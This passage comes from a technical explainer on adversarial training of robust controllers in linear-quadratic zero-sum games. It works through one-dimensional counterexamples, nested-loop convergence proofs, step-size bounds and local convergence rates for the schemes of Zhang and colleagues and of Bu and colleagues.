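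### Second failure: the controller destabilizes its own loop

Training can be unsafe even when it starts from a robustly stabilizing gain, as the second example of Zhang and colleagues shows. They started from K = −6.6, whose norm is 1.37, and gave each player long turns.

Without the adversary, the factor is −0.27, so the controller overshoots a little and the state changes sign at every step. The adversary does damage by reinforcing this overshoot, which requires a negative L. The Riccati equation gives P = 54.1, and the formula above then gives L = −2.5606, the value that Zhang and colleagues report. After the adversary's turn, the factor is −0.65 and the loop is still stable.

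Now the controller improves K while L stays at −2.5606. The adversary's penalty comes to 13.6x² at every step, whatever the controller does. The state weight in the controller's problem is therefore 1 − 13.6 = −12.6, and its cost from x = 1 is

J(K) = (K² − 12.6) / (1 − m²), where m = 2.316 + 0.45K

| Controller gain K | Factor m | Cost J |
|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 12.5 |
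| −4 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | −53.7 |
| −2.93 | 0.997 | −775 |

The cost keeps falling as K approaches −2.92, where the factor reaches 1, and tends to minus infinity there. Descent has no gain at which to stop before that point, because the Riccati equation for this problem has no real solution. Zhang and colleagues again found that even a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ leads into the unstable region if the updates continue long enough.

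Near the edge of stability, each unit of squared state adds about 9.6 to the controller's cost in state and effort penalties, but the adversary's penalty subtracts 13.6. The net effect is a reduction of about 4 per step, so the controller lowers its cost by keeping the state large for as long as possible. Early in the descent, the cost also falls because the controller improves, since a gain of −5 is better than −6.6 against this adversary. Later reductions come only from the adversary's penalty. The adversary would push less hard if it could respond, but it has to wait until its next turn.

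Removing the adversary's penalty from the controller's cost would give the controller an ordinary LQR problem with a coercive cost for every L. But the game would no longer be zero-sum, and its solution would change. Against the equilibrium adversary, L = 0.8834, the controller would choose K = −5.53 instead of −5.50. The difference is small in this system, but the scheme would no longer compute the intended H-infinity controller.

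In the example, Zhang and colleagues let each player take 100 steps of size 0.005 and report that the adversary converges within its turn. But with the natural gradient as they define it, 100 such steps bring L only to about −1.4. The run still fails, but one turn later. The controller responds to L = −1.4 with a gain of about −4.5, which is not robustly stabilizing, and in its second turn the adversary crosses the edge as it did in the first example.

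### Which robust starting gains are safe?

When both turns are long enough to find the exact optimum, the alternation becomes best-response dynamics, in which each player in turn switches to the best reply to the other's current strategy. Zhang and colleagues note that such dynamics need not converge in general. For the one-dimensional system, we can calculate exactly where they fail to converge.

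The controller has a best reply to L if the numerator is positive at both edges of its range, so that its cost tends to plus infinity there. The edge that matters is K = −(1.7 + 0.15L)/0.45, and the condition is

1 + (1.7 + 0.15L)²/0.2025 > 2.0736L²

This holds for L between −2.22 and 3.50. The adversary in the second example, at L = −2.56, is just outside this range. The control penalty can make up for a negative state weight as long as the weight is not too negative. Requiring a positive weight would restrict L to between −0.69 and 0.69, which excludes even the equilibrium value of 0.88.

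However, the best reply must also be robustly stabilizing, which means it must lie between −6.66 and −4.95. Otherwise, the adversary will have no best reply in the next turn. The table shows the first round from four starting gains, all robustly stabilizing.

| Starting gain K | Adversary's best reply L | Controller's best reply K | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −2.56 | none | the controller destabilizes the loop |
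| −6.4 | −1.13 | −4.68 | the adversary destabilizes the loop in its next turn |
| −6.2 | −0.46 | −5.02 | convergence to the equilibrium |
| −5 | 2.39 | −5.79 | convergence to the equilibrium |

Exact best replies lead to the equilibrium when the starting gain K is between about −6.26 and −4.95. They fail when it is between −6.66 and about −6.26, a range that covers about a quarter of the robustly stabilizing interval.

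The start at −6.4 shows how alternating training can turn a good controller into a bad one. This controller overshoots, so the adversary learns to push in the direction that makes the overshoot worse. But that push also counteracts the system's own growth. With the adversary fixed at L = −1.13, the uncontrolled system grows by a factor of 2.53 per step instead of 2.7, so the controller trains on a system that is easier to stabilize than the real one. Its gain weakens to −4.68, which is enough against this adversary but too weak against one that pushes the other way, as the next adversary does.

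Near the equilibrium, by contrast, alternating training converges. Starting from K = −5, the controller's next three values of K are −5.79, −5.34 and −5.58. These fall on alternate sides of the equilibrium at −5.50, and each round roughly halves the distance to it.

A robustly stable starting gain therefore guarantees stability only through the adversary's first turn. If the controller took only one small step from −6.4 before the adversary recomputed its reply, it would still be inside the robust interval, and the double-loop scheme relies on this.

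### Larger systems

Both failures extend to systems with any number of state variables. We can combine the one-dimensional system with other systems that do not interact with it to form one large system with block-diagonal matrices. The alternation still fails in the one-dimensional block, whatever happens in the others.

That construction shows that larger counterexamples exist, but not that they arise in systems that weren't designed to be counterexamples. In the supplement to their paper, Zhang and colleagues give non-convergent cases with several state variables. They drew the system matrices at random and kept those that satisfied their assumptions, chiefly that the game's Riccati equation has a suitable solution. In one case, the schemes they tested failed from the original starting gain, but all three update rules converged to the equilibrium gain after they moved the starting gain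 into the robustly stabilizing set. The system was unchanged, so the original starting gain caused the failure.

These cases make it unlikely that the failures are peculiar to one set of scalar constants, but they do not give a failure rate. Estimating one would require many random systems and a realistic way of choosing the starting gain, and the estimate would depend heavily on both.

### The reviewers' objections

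The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper by Zhang and colleagues in 2020. NeurIPS publishes its reviews, and several of the objections raised by the four reviewers concern the stability results.

The first reviewer asked whether the method assumed known system matrices. If so, the reviewer said, the paper should be labeled model-based, and classical robust control could presumably find the controller without adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues agreed that Riccati equations and matrix inequalities solve the problem when the model is known. They had assumed a known model to study the shape of the cost and the stability of the updates, and they argued that policy gradients are easier to extend to unknown models and large systems.

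Both failures occur with a known model, so noisy data cannot be the cause. Zhang and colleagues add that learning from samples would make the instability worse. This is plausible, because a noisy step can cross a stability boundary that an exact step would not, but the scalar examples do not test it.

The same reviewer objected that real systems are rarely linear everywhere. Zhang and colleagues replied that one could train a controller on a linear model of each operating region and combine the controllers, although the combination would have no global robustness guarantee.

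A third reviewer found the explanation of the second failure very vague and said it became clearer only in the supplement. The complaint is fair, because the main text moves from general remarks about best replies to a numerical example without working out the controller's cost, which explains the failure.

The fourth reviewer raised the most substantial point, that the paper does not rigorously prove that the robust stability condition is necessary. Zhang and colleagues call the condition "almost necessary" for the adversary's problem to have a solution and cite a textbook by Başar and Bernhard for the details. In one dimension, the three cases above show that no stabilizing L is optimal without the condition, and that "almost" covers only the borderline case, where the cost stays bounded but no gain attains the cost's upper limit.

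Training can succeed without meeting the condition. Zhang and colleagues observed that some runs converged from starting gains that were not robustly stabilizing when the players switched turns before fully optimizing. The first example shows why this is possible. The adversary takes about fifty steps of size 0.005 to reach the edge, so K = −4.6 is unsafe only if the controller's gain stays fixed for that long.

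The fourth reviewer also wanted assumptions on A, B and C instead of a condition on K and an assumption that the Riccati equation has a solution. Zhang and colleagues replied that their assumption about the equation was standard in robust control and weaker than direct conditions on the matrices, and cited a chapter of the same textbook. The reviewer could not find the argument in that chapter and kept a slightly negative opinion. The dispute matters little for the counterexamples, because the one-dimensional system has an equilibrium that can be checked by hand, but a user with a new system would want to know from the matrices alone whether the game has a solution.

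Three of the four reviewers recommended acceptance in the end. According to the meta-review, two reviewers doubted the paper's novelty because it builds heavily on work by Pinto and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, and on the 2019 paper on Nash equilibria. The meta-reviewer considered pointing out RARL's instabilities and addressing them in the LQ setting a sufficient contribution.

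## Which training scheme provably converges, and how fast?

Plain alternation fails because each player can train for a long time against an opponent that does not respond. The schemes proven to converge use nested loops, in which one player finds its best reply in an inner loop before each step the other takes in an outer loop. Starting from K = −6.6, alternation destabilizes the one-dimensional system. From the same starting point, the fastest nested scheme with the controller in the outer loop comes within 0.0002 of the equilibrium gain after three outer steps.

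### The two policy gradients

For a stabilizing pair (K, L), write M = A − BK − CL for the closed loop, and let P be the matrix for which xᵀPx is the total cost from state x. It solves the Lyapunov equation

P = Q + KᵀRuK − LᵀRwL + MᵀPM

In their 2019 paper on Nash equilibria, Zhang and colleagues derive the gradients of the cost with respect to the two gains. With the terms in M collected, they are

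∇K J = 2(RuK − BᵀPM)Σ

∇L J = −2(RwL + CᵀPM)Σ

where Σ is again the state correlation matrix. Each bracket compares the price of a player's own effort with the effect of that effort on the cost of the next state, and it is zero when the two balance. The natural policy gradient leaves out Σ and keeps only the bracket.

### One equilibrium in a nonconvex, nonconcave game

Gradient methods for minimax problems work best when the cost is convex for the minimizing player and concave for the maximizing one. The two failures of alternating training show that the LQ game has neither property. With K fixed at −4.6, the cost at L = 1 is 51.3, less than the average of its values at L = 0 and L = 2, which is 69.7, so the cost is not concave in L. With L fixed at −2.56, the cost at K = −3.5 is −0.8, far above the average of its values at K = −4 and K = −3, so it is not convex in K.

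The set of stabilizing pairs is also nonconvex in general. Bu and colleagues show that it is connected, so a method that takes small steps can in principle reach the equilibrium from any stabilizing pair without leaving the set.

In a general nonconvex-nonconcave game, gradient methods may cycle, or stop at a point where both gradients vanish but a player could still gain by moving further away. The 2019 paper rules out such false stopping points for the LQ game. Zhang and colleagues prove that a stabilizing pair with both gradients equal to zero is the Nash equilibrium if

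- Σ has full rank,
- CᵀPC − Rw is invertible, and
- P is positive definite.

Σ has full rank if the starting states vary in every direction, which is easy to arrange. The gradients are then zero only if both brackets are zero. These two conditions gave the game's Riccati equation, so P must solve it. In the one-dimensional system, the equation has two roots, 33.97 and −0.15. The negative root corresponds to a pair of gains that make the state grow by a factor of 2.78 per step, so requiring stability leaves only the equilibrium.

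The result applies only if the game has an equilibrium. The pair of gains found earlier for Rw = 0.5 is stabilizing, makes both gradients zero and meets all three conditions, but it is not an equilibrium because that game has none. The result also does not guarantee that a gradient method will reach the stationary point, or that the loop will stay stable on the way.

### Turning the game into a single optimization

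A nested scheme replaces the game with an ordinary optimization problem for the outer player. If the controller is in the outer loop, it minimizes its worst-case cost,

h(K) = the maximum of J(K, L) over all stabilizing L

The gradient of h is ∇K J evaluated at the pair (K, L(K)), where L(K) is the adversary's best reply to K. The rate at which L(K) changes with K does not affect the gradient, because it is multiplied by ∇L J, which is zero at the best reply. The same holds with the roles reversed, when the adversary maximizes g(L), the lowest cost that the controller can achieve against L.

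Neither function is defined everywhere. The controller has no best reply to some adversaries, and the adversary has none to a controller that is not robustly stabilizing. A convergence proof must show that the outer player's updates always stay where its function is defined. The three main proofs do this in different ways.

| Scheme | Outer player | Main condition | Outer rate with exact gradients |
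|---|---|---|---|
| Projected nested gradient (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) | adversary | Q − L\*ᵀRwL\* positive definite | O(1/t), linear near the equilibrium |
| Leader-follower (Bu and colleagues) | either | a start to which the inner player has a stabilizing best reply | natural gradient: sublinear, then linear; quasi-Newton: quadratic |
| Double loop (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) | controller | robustly stabilizing start | O(1/N), faster near the equilibrium |

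A linear rate means that each step multiplies the error by at most some fixed factor below 1. With a quadratic rate, the number of correct digits roughly doubles per step once the error is small. A rate of O(1/N) is sublinear and much slower, since ten times the accuracy takes ten times the steps.

### The adversary in the outer loop, with a projection

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the adversary in the outer loop because they did not know of a condition on K or a step size that would keep the system stable if the controller were there. After every step they project L onto the set where

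Q − LᵀRwL ≥ ζI

for a small positive ζ. Inside this set, the controller's problem is an ordinary LQR problem with a positive definite state weight. Its cost is coercive, so gradient descent in the inner loop stays stable and converges at a linear rate. The set is convex and compact, which makes the projection possible to compute.

The plain gradient, the natural gradient and the Gauss-Newton update, which also multiplies by the inverse of a matrix describing the curvature of the cost, all provably converge. The average squared size of the projected gradient over the first t steps is O(1/t). Once the iterates are near the equilibrium and the projection no longer changes them, the rate becomes linear.

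The condition on L\* excludes some ordinary games. In the one-dimensional system, the set leaves out the equilibrium gain of 0.883. Projected ascent from L = 0 would therefore stop at the set's edge, near 0.694, where the controller's best reply is −5.44 instead of −5.50. The O(1/t) bound still holds even though this point is not the equilibrium, because the projected gradient is zero there.

Zhang and colleagues consider the projection a proof device and ran their simulations without it. They tested two systems with three state variables. In one, the smallest eigenvalue of Q − L\*ᵀRwL\* was 0.87, and the cost rose steadily to its equilibrium value. In the other, it was −0.0011, which violates the condition, but the methods still converged, though not steadily. The condition therefore seems stronger than necessary for convergence.

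Bu and colleagues also object that the projection set might contain an L that leaves a system no controller can stabilize. The existence condition rules this out, although the set alone does not. Under that condition, K\* keeps the total cost bounded against every disturbance. Inside the set, each stage cost is at least ζ|x|², so the sum of |x|² is finite and the state decays. K\* therefore stabilizes the system with every L in the set.

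### Leader and follower, without a projection

Bu and colleagues remove the projection and the condition on L\*. They model their scheme on Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies to it. The leader, the outer player, takes natural gradient or quasi-Newton steps (their name for Gauss-Newton steps is quasi-Newton). The follower may use any of the three updates.

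Which player may lead depends on two conditions on P\*, of which at least one must hold. The adversary can lead if these matrices are positive definite:

Ru + BᵀP\*B and Rw − CᵀP\*C + CᵀP\*B(Ru + BᵀP\*B)⁻¹BᵀP\*C

The controller can lead if these are:

Rw − CᵀP\*C and Ru + BᵀP\*B + BᵀP\*C(Rw − CᵀP\*C)⁻¹CᵀP\*B

In H-infinity control, P\* is positive semidefinite and Rw − CᵀP\*C is positive definite, so all four matrices are positive definite and either player can lead. Which player leads matters only in more general games, which Bu and colleagues also allow.

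When the adversary leads, the convergence proof tracks the whole matrix P, not just the average cost. With a small enough step, the controller still has a stabilizing best reply and P does not decrease in any direction. Since P never exceeds P\*, it converges. A bound on the sum of the squared natural gradients gives the sublinear rate. Near the equilibrium, g is strongly concave and the rate becomes linear.

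They prove that, with quasi-Newton steps of size 1/2, the remaining gap in cost is at most a constant times the square of the previous gap. They believe this to be the first iterative method for the game's discrete-time Riccati equation with global quadratic convergence. The convergence is global in the sense that the inequality holds from the first step, but the inequality guarantees a fast decrease only once the gap is small compared with the inverse of the constant. Until then, convergence relies on the steady increase of P.

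An adversary-led scheme is easy to start if the undisturbed system can be stabilized and Q is positive definite, because the adversary can begin at L = 0 and the controller's first response is the LQR gain. However, the controllers produced during training may not be robust. Suppose Rw is 1 in the one-dimensional system, so that γ is also 1. The game has a solution, but the LQR gain has a norm of 1.24, which exceeds γ, so it is not robustly stabilizing. Stopping the training early would therefore leave a controller without the robustness guarantee.

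### The controller in the outer loop

The double-loop scheme that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020 puts the controller in the outer loop:

1. Start from a robustly stabilizing gain K₀.
2. With K fixed, start the adversary from a stabilizing L, such as L = 0, and take natural gradient steps until it reaches its best reply L(K).
3. Take one natural gradient step in K, with L fixed at L(K).
4. Go back to step 2.

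The inner loop converges at a linear rate if its step size is at most 1/(2‖Rw − CᵀPC‖), with P taken at the current pair. This permits much longer steps than the 0.005 used in the earlier failure example. At K = −6.6, the largest permitted first step is about 0.50. Starting from L = 0, three steps, each of the largest permitted size, bring L to −1.96, −2.51 and then −2.560, compared with the best reply of −2.5606.

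The outer loop is harder to control because the worst-case cost h is not coercive. It stays finite up to the edge of the robustly stabilizing set and is undefined beyond it. In the one-dimensional system, the set is an interval, and h is 64.7 at its lower end (K ≈ −6.66) and 48.4 at its upper end (K ≈ −4.95). A step from K = −6.6, where h is 54.1, could reach the upper end at a lower cost and then cross it, so checking that the cost falls does not guarantee that the controller stays robust.

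Zhang and colleagues nevertheless prove that the next gain is always robustly stabilizing if the step size satisfies

η ≤ 1/(2‖Ru + BᵀP̃B‖)

where P̃ is the modified cost matrix from the Riccati equation for the current K. No projection or penalty enforces this. In *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, Zhang, Hu and Başar had named the property implicit regularization.

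### Why the next gain is still robust

The argument uses the current P as a certificate for the next gain. Let K be robustly stabilizing, let P and P̃ come from its Riccati equation, and define

E = RuK − BᵀP̃(A − BK)

H = Ru + BᵀP̃B

When the adversary plays its best reply, PM equals P̃(A − BK), so the natural gradient of h is 2E. A natural gradient step therefore changes the gain from K to K′ = K − 2ηE.

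**Freeze P and test other gains.** For any gain K′, define the residual

R(K′) = Q + K′ᵀRuK′ + (A − BK′)ᵀP̃(A − BK′) − P

This residual is the right side of the Riccati equation minus the left, with K′ in place of K but the old P and P̃. It is zero when K′ = K.

The Bounded Real Lemma requires an expression in x and w to be negative. With the old P and the new gain K′, the largest value of this expression over all w, for a given x, is xᵀR(K′)x, where R(K′) is the residual. If R(K′) is negative definite, the old P therefore satisfies the lemma for K′, and K′ is robustly stabilizing. This check doesn't require solving a new Riccati equation.

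**Expand the residual.** With P̃ frozen, R is a quadratic function of K′. Writing D = K′ − K gives

R(K′) = DᵀE + EᵀD + DᵀHD

**Insert the step.** Setting D = −2ηE turns this into

R(K′) = −4ηEᵀ(I − ηH)E

If η is at most 1/(2‖H‖), then I − ηH is at least half the identity, and R(K′) ≤ −2ηEᵀE.

The inequality still has to be made strict. In one dimension it is strict unless E is zero, in which case K is already the equilibrium gain. Larger systems usually have fewer control inputs than states, so EᵀE is zero in some directions and R(K′) may be too. The 2019 H-infinity paper solves this by perturbing P slightly. Bu and colleagues argue by contradiction. For a controller that leads, suppose robust stability is first lost at some point on the line from K to K′. The loop with both players then has a mode v that does not decay. Comparing P with the cost matrix at that point forces Ev = 0, so the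 step leaves the controller's reaction to v unchanged. The original loop would therefore have the same non-decaying mode, which contradicts its stability.

The new cost matrix is never larger than the old one in any direction. P̃ and H therefore do not grow either, and a step size that is safe at K₀ remains safe for the rest of the run.

From K₀ = −6.6 in the one-dimensional system, the Riccati equation gives P = 54.12 and P̃ = 131.1. Then H = 27.55, E = −22.53, and the largest permitted step is 1/(2 × 27.55) = 0.01815. The next gain is

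K₁ = −6.6 + 2 × 0.01815 × 22.53 = −5.782

The residual at K₁, computed with the old P̃, is

1 + 5.782² + 131.1 × 0.098² − 54.12 = −18.4

where 0.098 is A − BK₁. It is negative, so K₁ is robustly stabilizing. The worst-case cost falls from 54.12 to 34.98, a little more than the residual guaranteed.

The step bound has little slack in this case. Bu and colleagues' condition allows a step twice as long, 0.0363, at which the residual is zero. That step gives K = −4.964, just inside the robust interval, and a step of 0.037 would put K outside it.

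This is also how the double loop differs from the alternation that failed at the same starting gain. In the alternation, the controller kept descending against L = −2.56 until the closed loop became unstable. In the double loop, the controller takes one step, to a gain of −5.782, where the adversary's best reply has changed sign to 0.40.

### Why the plain gradient can lose the property

The plain gradient is 2EΣ, and the extra factor Σ causes two separate problems.

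The step length matters near the edge of the robustly stabilizing set, where the adversary's best reply brings the closed loop close to instability. The state then decays very slowly, so Σ becomes very large. At K = −4.95, just inside the upper end of the interval, the worst-case factor is 0.945 and Σ is 9.3 for a start at x = 1. With a step size of 0.01, the natural gradient moves K to −5.24, while the plain gradient moves it to −7.66, far beyond the other end of the interval.

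Σ grows without limit closer to the edge, so no fixed step size is safe for the plain gradient from every robustly stabilizing starting point. The natural gradient does have such a step size, which is 0.011 in this system because P̃ stays below about 217 throughout the interval.

The plain gradient's other problem is its direction, which matters only in systems with several states. An example is two independent copies of the one-dimensional system with correlated starting states, where the first copy has gain K = −6.6 and the second has its equilibrium gain. A natural gradient step corrects the first controller and leaves the second unchanged. A plain gradient step also makes the first controller react to the second copy's state, because the correlation in Σ mixes the two. If only the second copy starts away from zero, this reaction wastes effort and raises the cost, which was optimal before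 the step. The average cost over the correlated starting states can still fall.

A plain gradient step can thus lower the average cost while P increases in some direction. The implicit-regularization argument then fails, because the old P no longer certifies the new gain. Bu and colleagues give the same reason for not extending their proof to a leader that uses the plain gradient. A short enough plain gradient step from inside the set still preserves robustness, because it always stays inside.

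Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper on derivative-free methods describes implicit regularization as a property of both the problem and the algorithm. In LQR, by contrast, the coercive cost keeps the controller stabilizing under any descent method with small enough steps.

### Gauss-Newton steps

The Gauss-Newton update multiplies the natural gradient by the inverse of H:

K′ = K − 2ηH⁻¹E

Inserting this into the expanded residual gives

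R(K′) = −4η(1 − η)EᵀH⁻¹E

which is never positive for step sizes up to 1, whatever the system. The user no longer has to estimate ‖H‖ to choose a safe step. The residual is lowest at η = 1/2, where the update simplifies to

K′ = H⁻¹BᵀP̃A

This gain minimizes R(K′) exactly, so each Gauss-Newton step solves the one-step control problem that the current P̃ defines, instead of moving a short distance towards its solution.

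With a single control input, H is a number, so the natural gradient with the largest permitted step coincides with Gauss-Newton at η = 1/2. The step from −6.6 to −5.782 was therefore also a Gauss-Newton step. Later steps differ if the natural gradient keeps its initial step size. The table shows the controller's gain after each outer step. In the last column, the adversary leads, starting from L = 0, and the controller plays its best response.

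| Outer steps | Controller leads, natural gradient (η = 0.01815) | Controller leads, Gauss-Newton | Adversary leads, Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.600 | −6.600 | −5.203 |
| 1 | −5.782 | −5.782 | −5.494 |
| 2 | −5.663 | −5.517 | −5.496 |
| 3 | −5.593 | −5.496 | −5.496 |

The Gauss-Newton errors in the middle column are 1.10, 0.29, 0.021 and 0.0001, which is the pattern of quadratic convergence. The natural gradient needs about fifteen steps for the same accuracy. The results in the last column benefit from a better start and a weak adversary, whose gain goes from 0 to 0.877 in a single correction, close to its equilibrium value of 0.883.

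Zhang and colleagues claim a superlinear rate for Gauss-Newton near the equilibrium, which is weaker than what Bu and colleagues claim. The main drawback of Gauss-Newton is that it needs the matrix H, which contains B. In their 2019 paper on Nash equilibria, Zhang and colleagues state that sampling cannot provide the Gauss-Newton update, and they build their model-free methods on only the plain and natural gradients.

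### From a sublinear to a linear rate

The O(1/N) rate of the double loop follows from the residual bound. Each step lowers P by at least 2ηEᵀE, and P can never fall below P\*. Adding up N steps gives

2η × (sum of the squared sizes of E) ≤ trace(P₀ − P\*)

so the smallest squared gradient among the first N steps is at most trace(P₀ − P\*)/(2ηN). In the one-dimensional system, the right side is about 555/N.

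That bound is very pessimistic here. The first step uses up 508 of the 555, and near the equilibrium each further step multiplies the error by about 0.57. The sum shows only that the gradients must become small at some point, not how their size relates to the distance from the equilibrium.

Gradient dominance supplies this relation. In LQR it holds at every stabilizing gain, which is how Fazel and colleagues obtained a linear rate from the start. For the LQ game, the 2019 and 2020 papers rely on it only near the equilibrium. The difficulty is in bounding P − P\*. The bound sums EᵀH⁻¹E along a trajectory on which the controller plays K\* and the adversary plays a reply based on the current P. Far from the equilibrium, P can be so large that this adversary is too strong, and the argument so far does not ensure that the trajectory decays and the sum stays finite.

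The sum is always finite if the game has a fixed number of steps. For such games, *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last iterate of a nested scheme with exact gradients converges globally at a linear rate. This is more useful than a bound on the average or the best gradient, because an engineer would normally deploy the last gain. Training must again start from a controller to which the adversary has a finite best reply.

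Exact gradients matter for the robustness guarantee as well as for the rate. Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that the perturbation of P in the earlier proof may leave an arbitrarily small margin between the iterates and the edge of the robust set. Any positive margin is enough when the next step is computed exactly, but an error in an estimated gradient could exceed the margin and push the controller out of the set.

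## Do simultaneous or few-step updates also converge?

The double-loop scheme requires the adversary's best reply before every controller step, and each reply can take many simulated trials. RARL instead gives each player a limited number of updates per turn. When each player takes one small step per turn, RARL provably converges in the LQ game if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. In experiments, this version also usually converged from more distant starting gains, as long as they were robustly stabilizing, but no proof covers those starts. Some runs with more updates per turn failed.

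### What the 2020 experiments found

In their 2020 study of RARL, Zhang and colleagues first shortened the inner loop by limiting the adversary to a fixed number of natural gradient steps, NL, for each controller step. Even NL = 1 worked well when the starting gain was robustly stabilizing. But in some cases with a finite NL above 1, runs from such gains did not converge, or lost robust stability on the way.

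They then let both players move at the same moment, with the same step size η:

K′ = K − η × (natural gradient in K)

L′ = L + η × (natural gradient in L)

This scheme, called simultaneous descent-ascent, also worked unexpectedly well from robustly stabilizing gains, and sometimes from others. On the one-dimensional system, with each player taking one step of size 0.005 at a time, it quickly reached the equilibrium after the starting gain was moved from −4.6 into the robustly stabilizing set.

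The main text describes these results in words and gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often each outcome occurs. Training can fail with several adversary steps, even though a single step usually works and a fully solved inner loop always does. The double-loop proof does not rule out these failures because it certifies the next controller using the cost matrix at the adversary's best reply. A partly trained adversary yields a different matrix, so the certificate no longer applies.

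### One step each from the two failed starts

Long turns destabilized the one-dimensional system from both K = −4.6 and K = −6.6. We ran simultaneous descent-ascent from the same two gains, with L = 0 and η = 0.05, ten times the step size that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Steps | K from −6.6 | L | K from −4.6 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.600 | 0 | −4.600 | 0 |
| 1 | −5.356 | −0.195 | −5.182 | 0.347 |
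| 2 | −5.193 | −0.030 | −5.298 | 0.487 |
| 5 | −5.298 | 0.437 | −5.419 | 0.705 |
| 10 | −5.444 | 0.760 | −5.475 | 0.834 |

Both runs approach the equilibrium at (−5.4957, 0.8834), although the controller's initial value of −4.6 is not robustly stabilizing. The controller moves into the robust interval on its first step, before the adversary has learned to do much damage.

The pair stays away from the edge of stability because the controller's steps have a larger effect there than the adversary's. Let m be the closed-loop factor and J the cost from x = 1. Near m = 1, J is very large in magnitude. If J is positive, one controller step changes m by about −2ηB²J and one adversary step changes it by about +2ηC²J. With B = −0.45 and C = −0.15, the controller's effect is nine times the adversary's, so the combined step moves the pair back into the stable region. If the adversary takes more than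 about nine steps per controller step, the combined effect moves the pair toward instability instead.

This protection also fails where J is negative, as it became during the alternating run from K = −6.6. Both effects then change sign, and the controller's step moves the pair towards the edge. A global proof would have to show that the iterates never enter such a region, or that they leave it in time. A fixed step size is also a problem, because J grows without limit near the edge and a step can overshoot the whole stable region.

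### Convergence close to the equilibrium

A linear approximation of the update rule determines whether simultaneous or few-step updates converge near the equilibrium. Our derivation starts from the gradient formulas that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019.

In one dimension, the natural descent-ascent step moves K and L in the directions

−2(RuK − BPm) and −2(RwL + CPm)

where P is the cost from x = 1 under the current pair. To see how these directions respond to a small deviation from the equilibrium, differentiate them with respect to K and L. The change in P drops out, because at the equilibrium neither player can change the cost to first order. The change in m is −B times the change in K, minus C times the change in L. The resulting matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, is

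| | Effect of a change in K | Effect of a change in L |
|---|---|---|
| on the direction of K | −2(Ru + B²P) = −15.76 | −2BCP = −4.59 |
| on the direction of L | +2BCP = +4.59 | −2(Rw − C²P) = −2.62 |

Its eigenvalues are −4.48 and −13.89. Each step multiplies the two corresponding components of the error by 1 − 4.48η and 1 − 13.89η, so the method converges locally for any step size below 2/13.89 ≈ 0.144. At η = 0.005, the slower component shrinks by 2.2 percent per step, so each further correct digit takes about a hundred steps. At η = 0.05, it shrinks by 22 percent per step, which matches the later rows of the table.

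Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for any parameters that satisfy the existence condition, Rw > C²P. The first diagonal entry is always negative, and the condition makes the second negative, so the trace is negative. The off-diagonal entries are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the determinant is a sum of two positive terms. A real 2×2 matrix with a negative trace and a positive determinant has eigenvalues with negative real parts.

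The same argument works for systems of any size. Small changes in the gains, stacked into one matrix, change the update direction by −2G times that matrix, where

G = [Ru + BᵀPB, BᵀPC; −CᵀPB, Rw − CᵀPC]

and the semicolon separates the two block rows. For a vector with parts a and b, the quadratic form of G is

aᵀ(Ru + BᵀPB)a + bᵀ(Rw − CᵀPC)b

because the cross terms cancel. This is positive for every nonzero vector, so all eigenvalues of −2G have negative real parts. Plain gradients multiply the update by the state correlation matrix Σ, which rescales the eigenvalues by positive numbers and leaves the signs of their real parts unchanged. Giving the two players different step sizes doesn't change those signs either. Two-timescale training, in which one player learns much faster than the other, is therefore locally convergent as well if both step sizes are small enough.

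The calculation does not establish how close to the equilibrium the start must be. In their 2021 paper on derivative-free methods, Zhang and colleagues warn that descent with several ascent steps, alternating descent-ascent and two-timescale descent-ascent can all diverge even with infinitesimal steps. This is consistent with the calculation, since a method that converges near the equilibrium can still diverge from a distant start.

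### When a turn is too long

Exact best replies are the limit of very long turns. The same derivatives give the slopes of the two reply functions at the equilibrium:

- If L rises by a small amount, the controller's best reply K changes by −BCP/(Ru + B²P) = −0.291 times that amount.
- If K rises by a small amount, the adversary's best reply L changes by BCP/(Rw − C²P) = 1.752 times that amount.

One full round multiplies a small error in K by the product of the slopes, −0.51. Alternating best replies therefore contract locally, as in the earlier run from K = −5, but they fail from K = −6.6, which is farther away.

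Local contraction is not guaranteed in every game. It fails if

(BCP)² ≥ (Ru + B²P)(Rw − C²P)

apart from the borderline case of equality, which the linear approximation cannot decide. The left side measures how strongly the players' moves interact, and the right side how strongly each player's own cost curves. In the one-dimensional system, weakening the penalty on the adversary brings this about. The game has a solution for every Rw above 0.8325, but alternating best replies contract only when Rw exceeds about 1.467. At Rw = 1, the slope product is −3.8, so an error of 0.01 in the controller's gain becomes 0.038 after one round and 0.14 after two. One-step descent-ascent still converges locally at that value of Rw, with eigenvalues of about −2 and −15.

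Between these extremes lie turns with a limited number of steps. Let a be the fraction of the controller's distance from its best reply that remains after its turn, and b the corresponding fraction for the adversary. In the linear approximation,

a = (1 − 2η(Ru + B²P))^NK and b = (1 − 2η(Rw − C²P))^NL

where NK and NL are the numbers of steps. Suppose η is small enough that neither player overshoots, so that a and b lie between 0 and 1, and write p for the slope product. The eigenvalues of one full round then solve

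λ² − (a + b + (1 − a)(1 − b)p)λ + ab = 0

Both are smaller than 1 in absolute value exactly when

|p| < (1 + a)(1 + b) / ((1 − a)(1 − b))

The right side is very large for short turns and falls to 1 as both turns become long. If |p| is below 1, as at Rw = 2.0736, the updates converge locally for turns of any length. At Rw = 1 with η = 0.005, they converge locally for equal turns of up to about 286 steps and diverge for longer ones. The double loop avoids this divergence even though b is zero, because the controller takes only one small step and a stays close to 1.

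Training can therefore fail even from a robustly stabilizing start if the turns are short enough to run but too long to converge. It is unclear whether this explains the failures that Zhang and colleagues observed, since other explanations, such as a large early step, would also fit.

### Why games without opposed costs are harder

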